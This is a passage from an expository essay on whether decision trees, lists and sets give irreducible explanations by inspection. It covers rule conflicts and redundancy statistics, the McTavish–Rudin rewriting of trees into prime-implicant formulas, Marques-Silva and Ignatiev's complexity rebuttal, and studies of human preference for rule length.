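The rules in a decision set are unordered, so an explanation doesn't have to rule out earlier rules, but rules may conflict or leave inputs uncovered. If rules conflict, the model needs a way to break the tie, and meeting a rule's condition no longer guarantees its class. A default rule covers the remaining inputs, but it has no condition of its own. As in a list, explaining a default prediction requires showing that every rule for another class fails.

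Some learning methods check for conflicts only on the instances in the dataset, so the rules can still conflict on new inputs. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev know of no method that rules out both conflicts and gaps, and they cite a conjecture that learning a set without either is harder than any NP-complete problem. But both points can only apply to methods that learn sets directly, because writing each path of a decision tree as a rule always produces a set without conflicts or gaps.

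Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, work out when a person can read an explanation from such a set. They prove two results for rules whose conditions have the form "feature = value":

- If a rule fires and cannot conflict with any rule for another class, its features are a sufficient set.
- If there are no conflicts anywhere in the set and the rule has no redundant condition, its features are an AXp.

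The lender's decision set meets both requirements. An applicant with neither a steady income nor a clean payment record triggers two rules, "IF x1 = 0 THEN 0" and "IF x2 = 0 THEN 0", and their conditions are exactly the two AXps. The tic-tac-toe tree can also be rewritten as a decision set of this kind. Class 1 gets five rules. One has the condition x1 = 1, and the other four cover the ways X can hold one corner from each diagonal. Class 0 gets two rules, one for when X holds neither the centre nor either corner of the first diagonal, and one for the same case with the second diagonal. The AXp {3, 5}, which was hard to see in the tree, is now the condition of a rule.

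The test for redundant conditions must take the default rule into account. Suppose a set contains "IF x1 = 1 AND x2 = 1 THEN 1" and "IF x1 = 0 THEN 0", with 1 as the default. The rules do not conflict, but x2 = 1 is redundant, because an input with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 gets class 1 by default.

Siala and colleagues distinguish two kinds of redundant condition. A condition is *locally* redundant if the rest of its rule already implies it, as "age over 10" would be in a rule that also requires "age over 18". It is *globally* redundant if other rules for the same class already cover the inputs that it excludes. They then looked for conflicts and redundant conditions in models from several standard toolkits, with a limit of one hour per model:

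| Toolkit and model | Models | Timed out | Conflicting rule pairs | Models with local redundancy | Models with global redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange, rule sets | 127 | 12 | about 50% | 1 | 13 |
| Boomer, rule sets | 180 | 16 | 99% | 6 | 20 |
| scikit-learn, classification trees | 196 | 21 | none | 123 | 175 |
| Interpretable AI, classification trees | 177 | 0 | none | 82 | 135 |

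The percentages in the fourth column are averages over pairs of rules that predict different classes. Trees cannot have conflicts, since each input follows one path, but most had redundant conditions. Among the trees with global redundancy, an average of 33% of the conditions were globally redundant for scikit-learn and 10% for Interpretable AI. In the rule sets, redundant conditions were uncommon but conflicts were widespread.

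Boomer's 99% is expected because it uses boosting, which combines the votes of many overlapping rules to improve accuracy, as Siala and colleagues acknowledge. Orange's figure is more informative, since its rule sets are supposed to be readable, and they had 175 rules on average. However, a pair of rules counts as conflicting if any possible input triggers both. The researchers ruled out only contradictory inputs, such as a length that is both 17 and over 30, so two rules that test different features will nearly always count as a conflict, even if no real case triggers both.

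## Does the argument defeat Rudin's position, and how was it received?

The AXps of the tic-tac-toe tree are easy to read once the tree is rewritten as a set of rules. In *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025), Rudin and four co-authors propose an algorithm that does this for any decision tree. They accept that a path through a tree often contains variables that the prediction doesn't need. They credit Izza and colleagues with this finding and do not cite the 2023 article. They therefore agree with Marques-Silva and Ignatiev about paths but draw a different conclusion. They keep the model, rewrite it as rules, and call the result "globally interpretable".

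### Writing a tree as a formula

McTavish and colleagues were mainly interested in a different problem: several trees can compute the same function. The lender could test income first or missed payments first, and the two trees would always give the same decision. But if the lender doesn't know an applicant's income, the tree that tests income first can't get past that test, even when a missed payment is enough to decide the outcome. McTavish and colleagues call trees that compute the same function *predictively equivalent*, and they want one representation for each set of equivalent trees.

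For the lender's tree, their method works like this:

1. Join all the paths that end in class 0 with OR. This gives x1 = 0 OR (x1 = 1 AND x2 = 0).
2. Find every prime implicant of class 0. There are two, x1 = 0 and x2 = 0.
3. Choose the smallest collection of prime implicants that covers every input of class 0. Here both are necessary, so the formula is x1 = 0 OR x2 = 0.
4. Do the same for class 1, which gives x1 = 1 AND x2 = 1.

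Steps 2 and 3 are the Quine–McCluskey method, which dates from the 1950s. Both versions of the lender's tree lead to the same two formulas. An applicant with a steady income and a missed payment satisfies the term x2 = 0, and {2} is the AXp. In general, every term is a prime implicant, so any term that an input satisfies gives an AXp for that input.

However, the shortest formula may not contain all the AXps. Suppose a tree tests x1 first, then x2 if x1 = 1 or x3 if x1 = 0, and predicts the value of the second feature it tests. The shortest formula for class 1 is (x1 = 1 AND x2 = 1) OR (x1 = 0 AND x3 = 1). For the input (1, 1, 1), it gives the AXp {1, 2}. But {2, 3} is also an AXp, because x2 = x3 = 1 guarantees class 1 on either branch. Finding every AXp requires the full list of prime implicants, called the Blake canonical form, which McTavish and colleagues also compute.

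Their experiments show that unnecessary tests cause practical problems, regardless of how people judge them as explanations. In one experiment, they hid each feature of each case with a probability of 50%. Across four datasets, the formulas gave a definite prediction for 2.4 to 3.9 times as many cases as following the path did. In another, they assigned a cost to each feature and used the full list of prime implicants to decide which one to buy next. This lowered the average cost of a prediction on all four datasets. A doctor who follows the path might order an expensive scan whose result can't change the prediction.

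### How long does the rewriting take?

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev responded in September 2025 with *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, in which they prove that the number of prime implicants can grow exponentially with the size of the tree. Their example has r pairs of features and one extra feature. When every feature is 1, changing either the extra feature or both members of any pair changes the prediction. A sufficient set must therefore include the extra feature and at least one member of each pair. There are 2^r ways to pick one member from each pair, and each gives a different AXp.

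The final formula does not grow like this. The paths that lead to a class already form an OR of ANDs, so the shortest formula is never larger than the tree. But the Quine–McCluskey method lists all the prime implicants before it chooses among them. The objection is therefore about computing time and memory, and a person might still find the finished formula easy to read.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev give polynomial-time algorithms for the same tasks. They find one AXp by dropping features one at a time, as in their earlier work. They check whether two trees are equivalent by comparing each path in one tree with every path in the other that predicts a different class. The trees are equivalent unless some input can follow both paths in one of these pairs.

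They timed both approaches on trees of the kind described above:

| Nodes | Features | Task | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 11 | Rewriting the tree | 40 seconds |
| 39 | 13 | Rewriting the tree | 2,789 seconds |
| 45 | 15 | Rewriting the tree | stopped after 150,000 seconds |
| 1,203 | 401 | Finding one AXp | 1.71 seconds |
| 1,203 | 401 | Testing equivalence | 3.7 seconds |
| 6,003 | 2,001 | Finding one AXp | 225 seconds |

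The gap is enormous, but the tasks are not quite the same. Rewriting a tree provides a reason for every possible input, while an AXp explains one prediction. Once the tree is rewritten, explanations take almost no computation. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev also state that they built these trees to trigger the worst case.

McTavish and colleagues argue that their method is efficient for trees with few leaves, which are the trees Rudin recommends. Their main experiments use trees at most three tests deep. When they tried depths of four and five, the runs for COMPAS and a wine dataset did not finish within 12 hours. They then skipped the simplification for formulas with more than eight variables. This experiment can repeat the simplification for each incomplete input, so 12 hours is not the time needed to rewrite one tree, but the result shows that the method can become slow on ordinary data with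 fairly small trees. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev add that larger trees occur in high-risk fields, and cite one for coronary artery disease with 161 nodes.

For missing data, McTavish and colleagues later added a much faster method that doesn't rewrite the tree. It follows both branches wherever a value is missing and makes a prediction if all the leaves it reaches give the same result. Izza and colleagues use the same check to see whether a set of features is sufficient.

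Marques-Silva and Ignatiev also question the method's correctness, because some functions have more than one shortest formula. A program might therefore give different formulas for two equivalent trees and wrongly report that they differ. McTavish and colleagues prevent this by sorting the prime implicants and requiring the program to make the same choice every time. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev doubt that anyone has formally guaranteed this consistency for the software library involved, but they do not report an error. Comparing the full lists of prime implicants would avoid the problem, since each function has only one such list.

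McTavish and colleagues commented in detail on drafts of the response, in which Marques-Silva and Ignatiev count them among researchers who have observed that even optimal decision trees need to be explained. That overstates the agreement, because the remedy McTavish and colleagues propose is a formula for the whole model that a person can read. For a small tree, that formula passes the 2023 comprehensibility test because each of its terms is an AXp. But an algorithm has to produce the formula first, so inspecting the original tree is still not enough.

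### Did Rudin promise irreducible reasons?

A tree with redundant paths can still satisfy Rudin's definitions of interpretability, which do not require irreducible reasons. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) conclude that trees, lists and sets are unsuitable for answering "why?" by hand "as long as model comprehensibility is premised on succinctness". Someone who rejects that premise can accept all their theorems and still agree with Rudin. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) again choose this premise in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, where they write that interpretability is generally accepted to be subjective and then treat it as succinctness for the purposes of their paper.

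Rudin can't dismiss succinctness entirely, because she recommends sparse models on the grounds that people can handle only about seven items at once. The 19-condition path in the coronary disease tree far exceeds that limit. But she would presumably respond by learning a smaller tree, which would have less to remove. The worst path in the tic-tac-toe tree has only three superfluous conditions.

Decision lists are a harder case for Rudin, because a person who quotes only the condition of the rule that fires may be giving a wrong reason, not just an unnecessarily long one. Rudin could reply that the order of the rules is part of the model, and that anyone who reads the list properly will take the earlier rules into account. That is a good answer for a list of three rules, but not for one of several hundred.

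Rudin mainly argues that an interpretable model is better than a black box with an approximate explanation. Redundant paths do not make approximate explanations more faithful. *Exact* explanations of black boxes are a more serious challenge to her argument. Ignatiev and colleagues compute sets of changes that are guaranteed to alter a prediction, and they report that this is efficient in practice for the tree ensembles and neural networks they tested. Where such methods work, Rudin's objection that the explanation misrepresents the model no longer applies.

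Simple models keep an advantage even then, because they are easier to explain exactly. According to the review of known results in *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026), finding the smallest set of changes that alters a prediction takes polynomial time for decision trees but is NP-hard for neural networks. Finding a smallest sufficient set is NP-hard even for trees and harder still for neural networks. These results support the reason that Marques-Silva and Ignatiev themselves give for using interpretable models.

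### Do people prefer shorter reasons?

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev did not test their assumption that people relate better to shorter rules, but many researchers in the field share it. Bassan and colleagues call it a well-established principle that smaller explanations are more interpretable, although most of the works they cite for it are mathematical. They also cite studies in which explanations stated as conditions helped people predict a model's output better than scores for each feature did. Those studies compare different kinds of explanation, so they don't show whether a shorter set of conditions is better than a longer one.

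In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-Based Models* (2020), Johannes Fürnkranz, Tomáš Kliegr and Heiko Paulheim directly studied how a rule's length affects how plausible people find it. They collected about 3,000 judgements from crowdworkers, who showed no strong preference for simple rules and in some domains slightly preferred longer ones. The researchers relate this to known biases such as the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge "A and B" to be more likely than A alone.

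This counts against the idea that people naturally favour short rules. However, people can find a rule plausible without understanding what the model does. Extra conditions might make an explanation both more convincing and more misleading, as "no juvenile crimes" could in the reoffending example. The case for irreducible reasons is therefore stronger if it is based on avoiding misunderstandings rather than on what people like.

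### Inputs that cannot occur

An AXp has to guarantee the prediction for every combination of feature values, including ones that never occur. One might object that the redundancy figures are unreliable, since some features look necessary only because of impossible inputs.

The objection is right about the definition, but it doesn't help the defender of path explanations. Excluding some inputs leaves fewer cases to cover, so every sufficient set remains sufficient, though some of its features may become unnecessary. Suppose nobody with a steady income misses a payment. The input (1, 0) is then impossible, so a steady income alone guarantees the loan. The successful applicant's AXp shrinks from {1, 2} to {1}, while the path still tests both features. Each AXp in the 2023 experiments would also stay the same or become reducible, so the true redundancy could be higher but not lower.

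The formulas of McTavish and colleagues have the same weakness. They turn numerical features into yes-or-no ones, such as "age under 5" and "age under 8". As described, their method also allows for the impossible case of someone who is under 5 but not under 8. A term can therefore contain both conditions, although the first implies the second. Their proof that no term contains a redundant variable applies only if all combinations of the yes-or-no features are possible.

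The objection is stronger for "why not?" questions. The successful applicant originally had two CXps, {1} and {2}. If (1, 0) is impossible, changing x2 alone no longer leads to a possible case, so {2} is not a useful answer. Researchers have developed versions of AXps and CXps that account for such constraints. But someone has to supply the constraints or extract them from data, and if a constraint is wrong, the explanation may have exceptions.

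Other critics think AXps are still too long. Bassan and colleagues report a common complaint that a guarantee without exceptions can make explanations excessively large or uninformative. One alternative is to require only that the chosen features preserve the prediction with a certain probability, such as 85%. In the tic-tac-toe tree, if all inputs are equally likely, 87.5% of those with x3 = 1 are assigned class 1, so {3} would meet that threshold, whereas the AXp is {3, 5}. But the tree predicts class 1 for 78% of all inputs anyway, so fixing x3 = 1 raises the probability only modestly. Finding an irreducible explanation of this kind is also NP-hard even for decision trees, whereas finding an ordinary AXp for them takes polynomial time.

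### Citations and related work

The article has had a modest reception. On 20 February 2026, almost three years after publication, the journal's page showed 14 citations, about 4,000 views and 1,100 downloads. The wider research on logic-based explanation has had more influence, including on McTavish and colleagues.

Ordyniak and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without citing the article. Using definitions from an earlier survey by Marques-Silva, they studied how hard it is to compute different explanations for decision trees, lists and sets. They found that even models designed to be interpretable can take exponential time to explain. They were struck that contrastive explanations are so much harder to compute for lists and sets than for trees, and suggest that the way a model organises its decisions can matter more than how simple its rules look. This independently supports the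 claim that a simple form does not guarantee easy explanations, but it concerns worst-case computing time, not what a person can see in a small model.

Recent work also uses AXps without treating them as the only proper answer to "why?". *EXPLAINER* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) presents a language in which users specify the kind of explanation they want from a model. They can ask for AXps or CXps, and also query which features are necessary or how much an input can change before the prediction does. Arenas and colleagues argue that no single concept of explanation is best for all users, models or applications. If they are right, a model that fails to provide AXps by inspection has a limitation but may still be interpretable.

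*(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-Hoc Interpretability for High-Stakes Domains* (Sokol and Vogt, 2023) makes an argument parallel to Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's. Designers build "ante-hoc" interpretability into a model from the start, as Rudin recommends. Sokol and Vogt argue that transparency is necessary for comprehensibility but not sufficient, because a transparent model may still need further processing before it yields a suitable explanation. This makes the distinction between interpretable models and models that need explaining less clear. They also object that definitions based on domain constraints, such as Rudin's, assume that users have technical and domain expertise and so leave out everyone else. Unlike Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, who propose one logical standard for all explanations, Sokol and Vogt want the requirements to depend on the application and the audience. For example,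 a loan applicant and the engineer who maintains the lender's model might need different explanations of the same decision.
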